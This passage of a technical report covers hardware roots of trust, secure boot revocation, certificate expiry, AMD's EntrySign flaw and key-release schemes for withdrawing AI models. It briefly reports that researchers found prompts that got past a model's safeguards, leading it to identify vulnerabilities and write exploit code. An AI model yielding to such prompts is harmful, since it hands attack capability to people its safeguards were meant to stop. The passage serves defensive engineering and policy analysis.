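The deny list is necessary because one entry on the allow list can cover thousands of programs, including some later found to have flaws. BootHole, which Eclypsium disclosed in 2020, was a bug in GRUB2, the program that starts most Linux systems. The flawed copies had valid signatures, so the remedy was to add them to the deny list. BlackLotus, a bootkit from 2023, replaced the current Windows boot manager with an older one that Microsoft had signed before anyone found its bug. Microsoft fixed the bug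 in May 2023, but according to Eclypsium, computers still accepted the older boot manager until administrators applied the new deny-list entries themselves.

A single change to a firmware counter would have blocked every older boot manager. But a counter works only if one maker numbers all the releases, whereas the deny list can block individual programs from many makers.

### The certificates that began expiring in June 2026

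Since 2012, Windows machines have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011. Microsoft gives these expiry dates:

| 2011 certificate | Expiry | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allow and deny lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' boot loaders, and start-up code on add-in cards |
| Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

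Microsoft states that machines without the 2023 replacement certificates start and run normally and still receive standard Windows updates. The old certificates remain on the allow list, and the firmware still accepts programs signed under them. Boot firmware generally ignores expiry dates, which is sensible because a flat battery can reset a computer's clock. Expiry therefore limits what Microsoft can sign after that date but has little effect on what the machine accepts.

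The firmware changes its deny list only if one of its KEKs verifies the signature on the change. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft lost the ability to sign with the 2011 KEK on 24 June. New revocations must therefore be signed with the 2023 key, and a machine that lacks the 2023 certificate rejects them. If someone finds another boot manager flaw like the one BlackLotus exploited, that machine will keep running the flawed boot manager even with secure boot switched on. It will also refuse boot loaders signed only under the 2023 certificates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state".

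Machines that missed the deadline can probably still get the new certificates through Windows updates. In July Microsoft said it would keep installing them this way for months. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers told administrators on 15 July that even a machine left on a shelf for months would get them when it reconnected. This is technically plausible, because the manufacturer's platform key is not expiring and can still authorise a new KEK. Eclypsium describes the gap as permanent for these machines unless their manufacturer supplies new firmware or someone repairs them by hand. That seems too strong, except for machines that never connect to Windows Update or whose firmware cannot take the change.

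It is hard to tell how many machines have the new certificates. Kundu reports in *Windows Secure Boot certificates set to expire in June* that Microsoft engineers claim all Windows 11 devices made since 2024 either ship with them or have received them. Windows Latest writes that the June update made most supported PCs eligible for automatic installation, but that a "meaningful number" still showed a warning status when the deadline passed. Microsoft's dated log of the rollout (2026) contains announcements and guidance but no count of updated machines. These sources suggest that most recent PCs have the new certificates, but they provide almost no information about servers.

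Some of the delay is deliberate. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) describes a pause on machines with known firmware problems. HP found that some of its PCs got stuck at the recovery screen of BitLocker, Windows's disk encryption, after a firmware update meant to prepare them for the new certificates. BitLocker can seal its key to a TPM register that records the secure boot settings, so changing those settings can lock the disk until someone enters a recovery key.

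Eclypsium lists several reasons why servers need more planning than PCs. Dell has supplied firmware with the new certificates for its 14th to 16th generations of PowerEdge servers, but will not for the 12th and 13th. Virtual machines each have their own allow and deny lists, so updating the host does not update them. Microsoft published separate guidance for confidential virtual machines in May 2026. Linux servers depend on the same certificates, because Microsoft's 2011 UEFI key signs the small program that starts most Linux distributions. If an operator deletes the old certificate before installing a newly signed copy of that program, the server will not start.

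Even after a successful update, a replacement motherboard or a reset to factory settings can bring back the 2011 lists while the disk holds a boot manager signed under the 2023 certificates. The firmware then refuses to start the boot manager. Eclypsium therefore recommends installing the manufacturer's firmware update first, so that the factory settings include the new certificates.

The old UEFI certificate covered both boot loaders and the start-up code on add-in cards. Microsoft has replaced it with a separate certificate for each. This is an improvement for servers full of GPUs and network cards, because an operator can now accept the cards' code without also accepting every third-party boot loader that Microsoft has signed.

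### Restoring trust in a flawed processor

When a processor has a bug in its microcode, the maker issues a patch, raises the security version number that the chip reports, and certifies a new attestation key for the new version. Verifiers then reject chips that still report the old number. Revoking the certificates of every affected chip would be a poor response, because there may be millions of chips and most are usable once patched.

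AMD had to do this after EntrySign, a flaw that Google's security researchers found in how its processors check microcode signatures. A microcode patch comes with the public key that verifies it, and the processor compares a short fingerprint of that key with a value built into the chip. AMD computed the fingerprint with a message authentication code where it needed a hash. A message authentication code resists forgery only while its key is secret, and the researchers found that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication from the first Zen generation to at least the fourth. Knowing that key, they could construct a different public key with the same fingerprint and sign their own microcode. They demonstrated this with a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

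An attacker needs administrator control of the host to load such a patch. A cloud operator, the party that SEV-SNP is meant to keep out, has that control.

Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix under embargo 83 days later, on 17 December. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, but Google held back the full details until 5 March to give operators time to re-establish trust in their confidential workloads. In April, AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected processors.

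The recovery relied on how SEV-SNP derives its attestation key. As in DICE, the key depends on a secret in the chip and on the firmware. SEV-SNP represents the firmware by the version numbers of the parts that matter to security, including the microcode. A patched processor therefore has a new key, and AMD issues a certificate for that chip at that version. AMD told customers they could confirm the fix in the attestation report, although some machines needed a further firmware update before the report showed it.

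Customers have to enforce the new minimum, which is easy to forget. Intel's sample verdict covers an Intel processor as well as the GPUs, and it lists the processor's status as "OutOfDate". The verdict dates from June 2026, but the processor's security level dates from May 2025, and the verdict lists six Intel advisories that apply to it. Intel's service still signed the verdict, and the overall GPU result is "true". A key broker that checked only that result would send a model's key to a server with known flaws in its processor.

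### The exposure window

After a key leaks or a version turns out to be flawed, some relying parties will go on accepting it for a while. The longest this can last is the sum of four delays:

exposure window = time to discover + time to publish + cache lifetime + reuse of an old verdict

Suppose that a verifier asks at 11:59 a.m. on Wednesday whether a GPU has been revoked, receives "good" and caches the answer for 24 hours. NVIDIA publishes the GPU's revocation at noon. At 11:58 a.m. on Thursday, the verifier uses the cached answer to pass the GPU. If its verdict is valid for five minutes, as in Intel's sample, a customer could rely on it until 12:03 p.m., just over 24 hours after the revocation.

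The first two delays are usually harder to predict. The table assumes that NVIDIA takes 12 hours to confirm and publish a revocation, and compares a theft that nobody notices for 30 days with one that the owner reports immediately:

| Delay | Unnoticed for 30 days | Reported at once | Reported at once, 1-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | 720 h | 0 h | 0 h |
| Publish | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
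| Cache | 24 h | 24 h | 1 h |
| Old verdict | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | 756 h 5 min | 36 h 5 min | 13 h 5 min |

Shortening the cache lifetime from 24 hours to one hour removes 64% of the window when the owner reports the theft at once, but only 3% when the theft goes unnoticed for a month. Operators can make this change themselves. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps each response until the user-set lifetime ends or the response's next update is due, whichever comes first.

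With EntrySign, discovery took by far the longest. The first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, so the flaw was present for more than seven years before Google reported it. A better status service can't shorten that kind of delay. The 131 days between report and disclosure were a deliberate tradeoff, because publishing sooner would have told attackers about the flaw before operators could fix it.

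A deny list in boot firmware has no cache lifetime, so the machine keeps its current list until a valid update arrives. For a server without the 2023 KEK, the third delay may last for the server's entire life.

### When the status service does not answer

A verifier that cannot fetch a certificate's status can either reject the machine or proceed without it. If it rejects the machine, a fault at NVIDIA can stop customers' services around the world. If it proceeds, anyone who can block the query can get a revoked certificate accepted.

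The second risk is worse when the operator is the suspect. An operator who controls the data centre's network can drop messages to the responder, and a verifier inside that data centre would then accept a revoked GPU. A customer can avoid this by running the verifier elsewhere, over a connection the operator does not control.

NVIDIA and Intel mostly refuse verification when a service they depend on fails. NVIDIA's remote service returns an error code and an empty set of claims if the OCSP query fails. Intel's combined service for processors and GPUs issues no verdict when NVIDIA's service is unavailable. A long delay can have the same effect, because the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel advises customers to build in retries and to supply an NVIDIA access key for production work, because NVIDIA guarantees no level of service without one.

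Caching means that fewer machines face this choice during an outage. If a thousand machines have cached answers that last 24 hours and expire evenly through the day, about 125 of those answers will expire during a three-hour outage. If the verifier renews each answer after 12 hours, none will expire during an outage shorter than 12 hours. Renewing early does not lengthen the exposure window, because the verifier never uses an answer past its next-update time.

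For longer outages, an operator might let machines that already hold a model's key continue for a fixed grace period, while refusing keys to machines that are just starting. This keeps the service running and stops a revoked machine from joining it. But the grace period adds to the exposure window, so two days of grace would extend the 36-hour case in the table to 84 hours.

### Sites without an internet connection

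An air-gapped site has no outside network connection, so its queries to outside services normally fail. Running the verifier locally does not solve this, because the local verifier described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still depends on the company's cloud services, as does Intel's local option for GPUs.

For such sites NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that caches reference values and OCSP data, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* lists a ready-made container and a bundle of source code in the company's subscriber catalogue, so customers can examine what they install.

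Many supposedly isolated sites allow a few approved connections. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a setting for such sites that lets servers reach either NVIDIA's endpoint or a local cache, with the rest of the internet blocked. If the servers use the cache, only the cache needs internet access. Because NVIDIA signs the answers, an intruder on the cache cannot forge a "good" answer, but can withhold new answers and serve old ones until they expire. The verifier also needs a clock that the intruder cannot set back, or it could accept expired answers.

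At a site with no connection, somebody has to carry the data in. If answers last 24 hours, as in NVIDIA's sample, somebody has to do this every day. A site with weekly deliveries would have to extend its cache term from 24 hours to 168 and accept answers up to a week old.

A technician could instead carry the GPU's evidence out to be checked. NVIDIA's command-line tool can save the evidence to a file and verify it later on another machine. The technician could bring in a nonce from a connected office, have the GPU include it in its signed report, and take the file back to be checked against current revocations. The verdict describes the GPU as it was when the technician collected the evidence, so the time spent carrying the file out and the verdict back in also counts towards the exposure window.

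## Updating and withdrawing models by controlling their keys

To withdraw a firmware version, its maker has to change what devices or verifiers accept. A model provider can also ship the weights encrypted and decide, each time a machine starts, whether to give it the key. Refusing the key prevents a server that is switched off from decrypting the weights when it restarts, but doesn't affect a server that already has them in memory. People use "withdraw" for several acts, which obscures this difference.

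### Four acts with one name

A provider that says it is withdrawing a model could mean any of these:

- It ends a hosted service, so that servers under its control stop answering requests. The weights stay where they are.
- It refuses a decryption key, so that a machine holding the encrypted weights can't decrypt them the next time it tries.
- It marks a signed model as no longer approved. Software that reads the mark can reject the model, but the file and its signature stay the same.
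- It erases the weights, removing a copy from memory and storage.

Ending a hosted service doesn't require a hardware root of trust, because whoever runs the servers can refuse requests. Publishing a mark doesn't require one either. But a remote party needs attestation to make a reluctant operator's software obey the mark.

Key refusal depends most on the hardware. If a broker has already sent a key to an ordinary server, the server's administrator could have copied it, and refusing to send it again would achieve nothing. Before sending a key, the broker therefore needs evidence that the key will stay inside a trusted execution environment. Anyone can erase a file, but convincing someone else that it was erased requires attested code, and the evidence covers only the copy that this code controls.

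### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and cut off every user three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mythos 5 is a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

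Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a restriction on foreigners became a suspension for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, led to the order. Given these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

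Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over such a narrow finding. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. This is a company's account of its own product. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two positions.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and that customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud still had to wait. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

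Anthropic could carry out the suspension quickly, completely and reversibly because its customers had never held the weights. A hardware root of trust would not have allowed a narrower suspension, since attestation identifies machines and software, not the user's nationality. Running the model on its own service also made the repair easier. Anthropic put a new classifier in front of the model, whereas a customer running the model on its own servers would have had to install new software and get that software's measurements approved.

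### How a key reaches a customer's machine

Some customers want to run a proprietary model on their own servers. According to NVIDIA, they want to protect sensitive data, depend less on metered services and predict costs better. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell, SpaceXAI, the speech company Deepgram and the security firm Fortanix as companies using its hardware to protect model weights on customers' premises.

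NVIDIA has a reference architecture for such deployments, which NVIDIA last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence:

1. The model provider builds and signs an image of a virtual machine, meaning a file with its operating system and programs. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy that states what a machine must prove to get the key.
2. The provider loads the key and the policy into a key management system on the customer's premises.
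3. The platform operator, which may be the customer, configures the server, puts the GPU into confidential mode and starts the provider's image.
4. The virtual machine sends the verifier evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its own software, and the verifier checks it against the provider's policy.
5. The key broker, which is part of the key management system, confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided. It then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
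6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image holds the program that runs the model, the attestation software and very little else. The provider disables remote login. The encrypted weights can be stored in the image, on a separate disk or in online storage, because the host can read only ciphertext in each case.

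A provider may be unable to withdraw a model if the key management system is in the customer's building. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* recommends that the provider control the policy for the model's key while the customer controls infrastructure and availability. But the customer can then unplug the cable that delivers new policies, and the system would presumably keep applying the last policy it received. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design also doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. A provider that wants to be able to withdraw its model should run the key broker itself, or make the local broker's authority expire unless the provider renews it.

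NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for containers, which are packaged applications. A machine that passes attestation receives a token, then presents it to request a particular key. The token records the result of an earlier check, so it can become outdated. If the provider disables the key between these two steps, the broker will still release it unless it checks the current policy when it receives the token.

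### Replacing version 1 with version 2

Suppose a hospital runs version 1 of a model that reads scans, and the provider has finished version 2. NVIDIA requires the parties to register the new file's details, update the key policy and retire old keys under the provider's control. In practice the change could go like this:

1. The provider encrypts version 2 with a new key, and registers the file's digest and the key's identifier.
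2. The provider adds a rule that releases the new key to machines running an approved image. If version 2 needs a new program to run it, the image's measurements change too, and the provider has to approve them first.
3. The hospital starts version 2 on one server, while the others stay on version 1, and compares their readings of the same scans.
4. The hospital moves the remaining servers to version 2.
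5. The provider disables the key for version 1, and the hospital confirms that a test machine asking for it gets a refusal.

The new digest lets the virtual machine confirm that it fetched the right file. Because version 2 has its own key, the provider can withdraw version 1 without also stopping version 2.

The same reasoning applies to customers. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes giving each customer a unique decryption key and storing it in the key broker with that customer's expected measurements, so a provider can cut off one customer without affecting the others. Twenty customers and three versions would require 60 keys. Encrypting a file of several hundred gigabytes 20 times would be wasteful, so a provider can encrypt each version once and then encrypt, or "wrap", that version's short key separately for each customer. However,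 a customer who extracted a version's key could decrypt every customer's copy of that version.

The broker's answers change as the replacement proceeds:

| Stage | Request for version 1's key | Request for version 2's key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Release | No such key |
| Overlap | Release | Release |
| Version 1 retired | Refuse | Release |
| Emergency stop on version 2 | Refuse | Refuse |

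The last row is the one to plan for, because if version 2 starts missing tumours a week after the provider retired version 1, an emergency stop leaves the hospital with no model. The provider can avoid this by disabling the old key without destroying it, and re-enabling it if version 2 fails. Destroying the key makes sense once everyone agrees that version 1 should never run again.

NVIDIA treats emergency disablement as a separate kind of change, with its own documented authority, audit record and recovery procedure. The record must state who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how recovery is approved. NVIDIA notes that disabling key release can stop approved workloads as well as suspect ones, which is useful when the provider doesn't yet know what has gone wrong. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the provider disables a key, and decryption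 should fail while the machine starts.

The customer can't override a provider's decision to stop a model by repairing the system it runs on. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the platform operator relaunch or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but this doesn't entitle the operator to the keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the old policy no longer matches, and the broker releases no keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. A hospital engineer who fixes a start-up file at night may therefore have to wait until the provider's staff are available, even when the provider doesn't want to stop the model.

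### A valid signature on an old model

Retiring a key blocks version 1 only if its weights are encrypted, but many models circulate as unencrypted files with a signature that shows who published them.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Replacing any of these files could change the model's behaviour, so the format uses a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing leaves the model unchanged.

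NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used this method since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs an open-source tool that recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

As with firmware, a model's signature stays mathematically valid after someone finds a flaw in the model. Suppose an attacker can make version 1 reveal patients' names, and version 2 fixes this. An intruder who controls the hospital's download server could rename version 1 as version 2 and supply version 1's genuine signature. The hashes match and the signature is valid, so the tool reports success.

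Including the version number in the signed bundle helps block an outdated model only if the checker is set to require a newer version. The OpenSSF format treats the version as optional metadata, and NVIDIA's published command takes the model, the signature and the certificate, but no minimum version. The user chooses the version earlier, by typing its full name into the download command. That works for a careful person but poorly for an automated system that fetches "the latest" from a server it can't fully trust.

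The provider could revoke the certificate for the signing key, but as with firmware, this would also affect every other model signed with that key. A better remedy is a second, much smaller signed file that lists which versions the provider currently approves. For the hospital's model it might contain:

- the model's name and the digest of version 2
- the minimum version, 2
- a statement number, 41
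- an expiry date one week away

The checker accepts a model only if all of these conditions hold:

valid signatures on model and statement

digest on the approved list, and version ≥ minimum

statement not expired, and statement number ≥ highest number seen

The last line is there because an intruder can roll back statements too. Statement 40 approved version 1, and its signature is still valid. The expiry date limits how long an intruder can keep using it. The statement number stops this sooner, because a checker that has received statement 41 will reject statement 40.

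However, the checker has to store the number 41, and in a virtual machine the host controls the disk. As with a rewritable firmware counter, a hostile operator could restore an old copy, on which the highest number is still 40. The number has to be somewhere the operator can't roll back, such as a replay-resistant counter in hardware or a key broker that the provider runs. The broker is the easier option because it already decides whether to allow each start, and it can compare the requested model with the newest statement before it releases any key.

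NVIDIA's architecture allows a rule that version 2 replaces version 1, but the people who set up the deployment have to write it. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for each deployment to define the digest and signature of the model file, how caches behave, and how reference values expire or get revoked.

The key-release policy also has to account for the program that runs the model. If an old virtual machine image has a security hole and the broker will release version 2's key to it, an intruder can start that image, obtain the key and steal the new weights through the hole. The policy should therefore allow the release of version 2's key only to images without known holes.

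### A stopped server and a running one

Refusing to release a key works best when the server is switched off, because its disk holds only ciphertext and its memory no longer holds the decrypted weights or the key. When the server restarts, its virtual machine must request the key from the broker, which refuses to release it.

This assumes that the virtual machine never saved the key. If it had sealed a copy to its own measurements, it could restart without requesting the key again. NVIDIA allows protected software to write readable model files to encrypted storage inside the virtual machine only when the policy permits, and has it delete temporary copies at shutdown. A provider that wants to be able to withdraw a model should also forbid saving the key.

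Disabling the key does not affect a server that is already running, because its virtual machine obtained the key at start-up and still holds the decrypted weights. The change takes effect only at the next restart. NVIDIA's acceptance test likewise checks only that decryption fails during start-up.

A customer that expects a refusal also has a reason to put off restarting, and firmware fixes usually need a restart. The withdrawn model could then keep running on a server that becomes less secure as it misses fixes. Some restarts are unavoidable, such as when a server in Protected PCIe mode runs out of one-time values for its encryption, but waiting for one would be a poor way to shut down the model.

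Usually the provider can ask the customer to shut the model down. A cooperative customer will do so within minutes, and NVIDIA's design lets the platform operator power off the machine at any time. The provider needs a technical mechanism for a customer that refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its servers.

### A one-hour key lease

A lease is permission to use a key for a limited time. Suppose the broker releases a model's key at 9:00 with a one-hour lease, and the virtual machine tries to renew it every 45 minutes by sending new evidence. The provider withdraws the model at 9:20.

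- At 9:20 nothing happens on the server. The model goes on answering.
- At 9:45 the virtual machine asks for a renewal, and the broker refuses.
- At 10:00 the lease ends.

The code in the virtual machine determines what happens at 10:00. An ordinary program for running models uses the key at 9:00 to decrypt the weights and does not need it again. If it deletes the key at 10:00, the model keeps answering requests, because the weights are still readable in GPU memory. The model also keeps answering if the broker records the lease as expired but the program does nothing in response. Expiry stops the model only if the program refuses further requests and then either overwrites the weights in CPU and GPU memory or shuts down the virtual machine.

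The provider writes the code that enforces the lease, puts it into the image and has the broker release the key only to machines whose measurements, as reported by the hardware root of trust, match that image. An operator who removed the lease code would change the measurements and never get the key. The guarantee still depends on the code being sound, because an intruder who exploited a bug in the running program could disable the timer or copy the weights out before 10:00 without changing the measurement taken at start-up.

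The operator could also try to extend a lease by slowing the clock or delaying an approval. A virtual machine normally gets its time from the host, so a host that ran the clock at half speed would make a one-hour lease last two hours. The lease code needs a timer that the host can't slow, which some confidential virtual machines have. It should also count each lease from when it sends the request. If it counted from when the answer arrived, the host could hold back an approval for hours and use it to start a lease after the provider had withdrawn the model.

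In general, if a lease lasts L and the virtual machine renews it every R, then:

time from withdrawal to stop = between L − R and L

longest outage the service is certain to survive = L − R

In the example, the provider withdrew the model 20 minutes after the last approval, so the copy ran for another 40 minutes. If the provider had withdrawn it at 9:46, just after a successful renewal, the copy would have run until 10:45. The outage figure matters because a virtual machine can't distinguish a broken broker from an operator who has cut the cable, and it has to stop in both cases.

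| Lease | Renewal | Longest time to stop | Outage survived for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 45 minutes | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour | 55 minutes |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | 29 days |

Frequent renewal is clearly worth having because it protects against outages without further delaying a withdrawal. Any protection beyond that does delay withdrawal, because a service that can run for a day without the broker can also run for a day after the provider has withdrawn it.

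Halting is better if the provider expects to restore the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The program could stop answering but keep the weights in protected memory, so that it can resume quickly. Erasing is better if the provider is worried about theft, because weights that are no longer in memory can't leak from it, but the server then has to decrypt the whole model again when permission is restored.

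NVIDIA's published sequence releases the key at start-up and contains no lease. In the version built with Fortanix's products, the virtual machine sends regular attestation "heartbeats", but NVIDIA lists these as signals for operators to monitor. A provider that wants a missed heartbeat to stop the model would have to write that behaviour into its own image.

### Devices without a connection, weights without a key

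A device that is offline for months can't renew an hourly lease. The provider could give it a year-long lease, if the device has a clock that its owner can't set back, or limit the number of uses instead. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built a system that limits the number of uses on microcontrollers, the cheap small processors in sensors and motors.

In this design, the customer asks the provider for permission to use a model on a specific device. The provider issues a token that states how many times, or how often, the device may run it. A small protected part of the chip checks this permission before each run. The program that runs the model sits outside that part, in an area of ordinary memory that the protected part shields, so a bug in the program can't spread to the chip's most sensitive code. On a development board, the design added 0.83 milliseconds, or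 0.07%, to a run.

Kiri and colleagues designed the limit to stop thieves from reconstructing a model by querying it a huge number of times. The limit would also work as a slow way to withdraw a model. A device allowed 1,000 runs that uses 100 a day will stop after ten days without being sent a message. The provider can't shorten those ten days, so it has to choose the allowance before it knows whether anything will go wrong.

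The design assumes that software outside the protected part can't alter its stored data. Its threat model excludes fault injection and hardware modification, both of which the device's owner could attempt. Kiri and colleagues also mention devices that detect pedestrians and trigger a vehicle's brakes, where it could be dangerous for the allowance to run out while the vehicle is moving. Such a device should warn its owner well in advance and refuse to start a journey rather than stop during one.

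None of these methods work on openly published weights. The files aren't encrypted, so there is no key to withhold. Anyone can run them with any program on any machine with enough memory, so there need not be any attested code to count uses or erase the weights. NVIDIA's catalogue has offered a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. If NVIDIA removed that entry, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have a working copy with a valid signature.

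The publisher can still stop distributing the files and remove the model from its approved list. Companies that follow such lists would then stop using it, which helps when the problem is an unintended flaw. These steps won't affect someone who wants the model for what it can do. The same limits apply to encrypted weights once someone obtains a readable copy, and the provider may not know about the leak.

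### Control for the provider, continuity for the customer

Under NVIDIA's architecture, the provider can withhold the key, and the operator can switch off the machine, block its network or decline to start it, so the model runs only while both allow it. A customer that moved the model in-house to depend less on the provider has only partly succeeded. It keeps its data in-house and may have steadier costs, but it still needs the provider's key to start the model.

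The Fable 5 suspension shows how this could hurt customers, who lost a model for 19 days without notice over a dispute in which they had no part. If some of them had run it on their own servers with Anthropic's keys, Anthropic might well have had to disable those keys too, since it would have known even less about who was using each machine. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its hosted customers could switch to those, but a hospital with only one approved model for reading scans might have no alternative.

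A provider has a strong case for stopping a model immediately when the model could help someone do serious harm, or when its answers have become dangerous to the people relying on them. The case is much weaker when a customer is late with a payment, or when the provider would rather sell a newer version. The same switch works in all these cases, and the hardware can't check the provider's reason for using it. The contract therefore has to limit immediate stops to a few stated grounds and require months of notice for everything else.

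More dangerous models should have shorter leases. An hour seems reasonable for a model that can break into computers better than nearly any human expert. For a scan reader, a 30-day lease renewed daily makes more sense, because brokers and networks probably fail more often than scan readers become dangerous. With an hourly lease, most of the hospital's stoppages would be accidental.

Customers can reduce the remaining risk, though each option has a drawback. They can run several key brokers in different buildings, but NVIDIA leaves this to the operator and doesn't include it in the general release of its container version. They can ask the provider to deposit keys with a third party in case it goes bankrupt, but this adds another place from which the keys could be stolen. Or they can keep an openly published model tested and ready, even if it is somewhat worse, because nobody can recall it.

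The customer should also rehearse stopping the model before relying on it. NVIDIA's acceptance tests already use a harmless sample key to check that an approved machine can obtain a key. The two parties could disable that sample key, observe how the service responds, and time its recovery.

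## Faults that an update cannot repair

Refusing a key, revoking a certificate and raising a minimum version all depend on the chip protecting its secrets and measuring its firmware correctly. If the chip is faulty, the maker may be unable to repair it remotely, because an update can change only what the factory left changeable.

### Which remedy works for which fault

| Fault | Patch | Revoke certificates | Replace the chip |
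|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed updateable firmware | Restores trust, once verifiers reject the old version | Helps to block the old version | Unnecessary |
| Flawed read-only code or circuitry | Works only if changeable code can avoid the flaw | Keeps the chips out of use without repairing them | Restores trust, if the new chip has a corrected design |
| Stolen device secret | Doesn't help | Stops the thief, if someone notices the theft | Gives the owner a usable machine again |
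| Malicious circuit | Can't remove it | Works only if someone knows which chips have it | Restores trust, if the new chip comes from a clean source |

Flawed firmware is the easiest case. AMD recovered from EntrySign with a patch and new attestation keys, and customers kept their processors.

Updates can repair some flaws in circuitry. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a fault that let whoever controlled the host run code inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD released microcode updates for it in July and October 2025, so the microcode evidently had enough control over the faulty circuit to address the flaw. Other flaws are in parts of a chip that no update can change. Starbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2020, broke the encryption that protects designs loaded onto AMD's 7-series reprogrammable chips. According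 to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, the researchers said that only replacing the chip would fix it.

A patch doesn't help against a stolen device secret, because the thief can compute the DICE keys for the patched firmware too. Revoking the chip's certificate helps, but it leaves the owner with a working chip that verifiers reject. If the thief used a flaw shared by every chip of that model, they can buy another chip and repeat the attack.

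### Looking for flaws before manufacture

NCC Group's audit of Caliptra found a mistake in boot ROM code while the developers could still fix it. In *Caliptra Security Assessment*, Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) report that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM and firmware. They found a high-risk flaw in the ROM code that verifies firmware. A malicious main chip could have presented clean firmware for the check and run malicious firmware in its place. The Caliptra team had fixed every reported flaw by 13 October 2023, four months before version 1.0.

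The consultants who reviewed Caliptra could not read everything in thirty days. Its developers write the firmware in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but hundreds of blocks of code bypass some of Rust's checks. The consultants concentrated on the blocks that an attacker could reach. They also found gaps in the defences against glitch attacks, and warned that software defences only lower an attacker's success rate. They considered sensors in the silicon more effective, because an attacker who has the device can keep trying.

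Three years later, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, automated much of this kind of search with AI agents. They scanned six parts of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for the chips that check a server's other components. These parts contain about 72,000 lines of code. Most of it is firmware, but about a third is hardware description code, from which engineers generate a chip's circuits. The search works like this:

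1. One agent reads the project's documents and summarises its trust boundaries and deliberate countermeasures. Nearly all the agents also receive a threat model of at most 90 lines.
2. A separate agent audits each file and reports possible flaws.
3. Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
4. A reviewing agent tries to reject each remaining report.
5. For each survivor, an agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw, and runs it with the project's own testing tools. A program marks the test as unverified if it changed the code under examination.
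6. The reviewing agent inspects the test and its output.

The agents need the summary because correct code in a root of trust can look wrong. OpenTitan's first changeable stage checks some values twice in a row, which seems redundant but prevents a single glitch from skipping the check. An agent without this background might report the repetition as a mistake or miss a place that lacks the second check.

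The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown flaws relevant to security:

| Part | Changeable after manufacture? | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's main runtime firmware | Yes | 37 |
| Boot ROM and protocol code for Caliptra's companion controller | Partly | 9 |
| Caliptra's code for deriving other components' identities | Yes | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first changeable stage | Yes | 3 |
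| OpenTitan's top-level circuit design | No | 5 |
| OpenPRoT's services | Yes | 10 |

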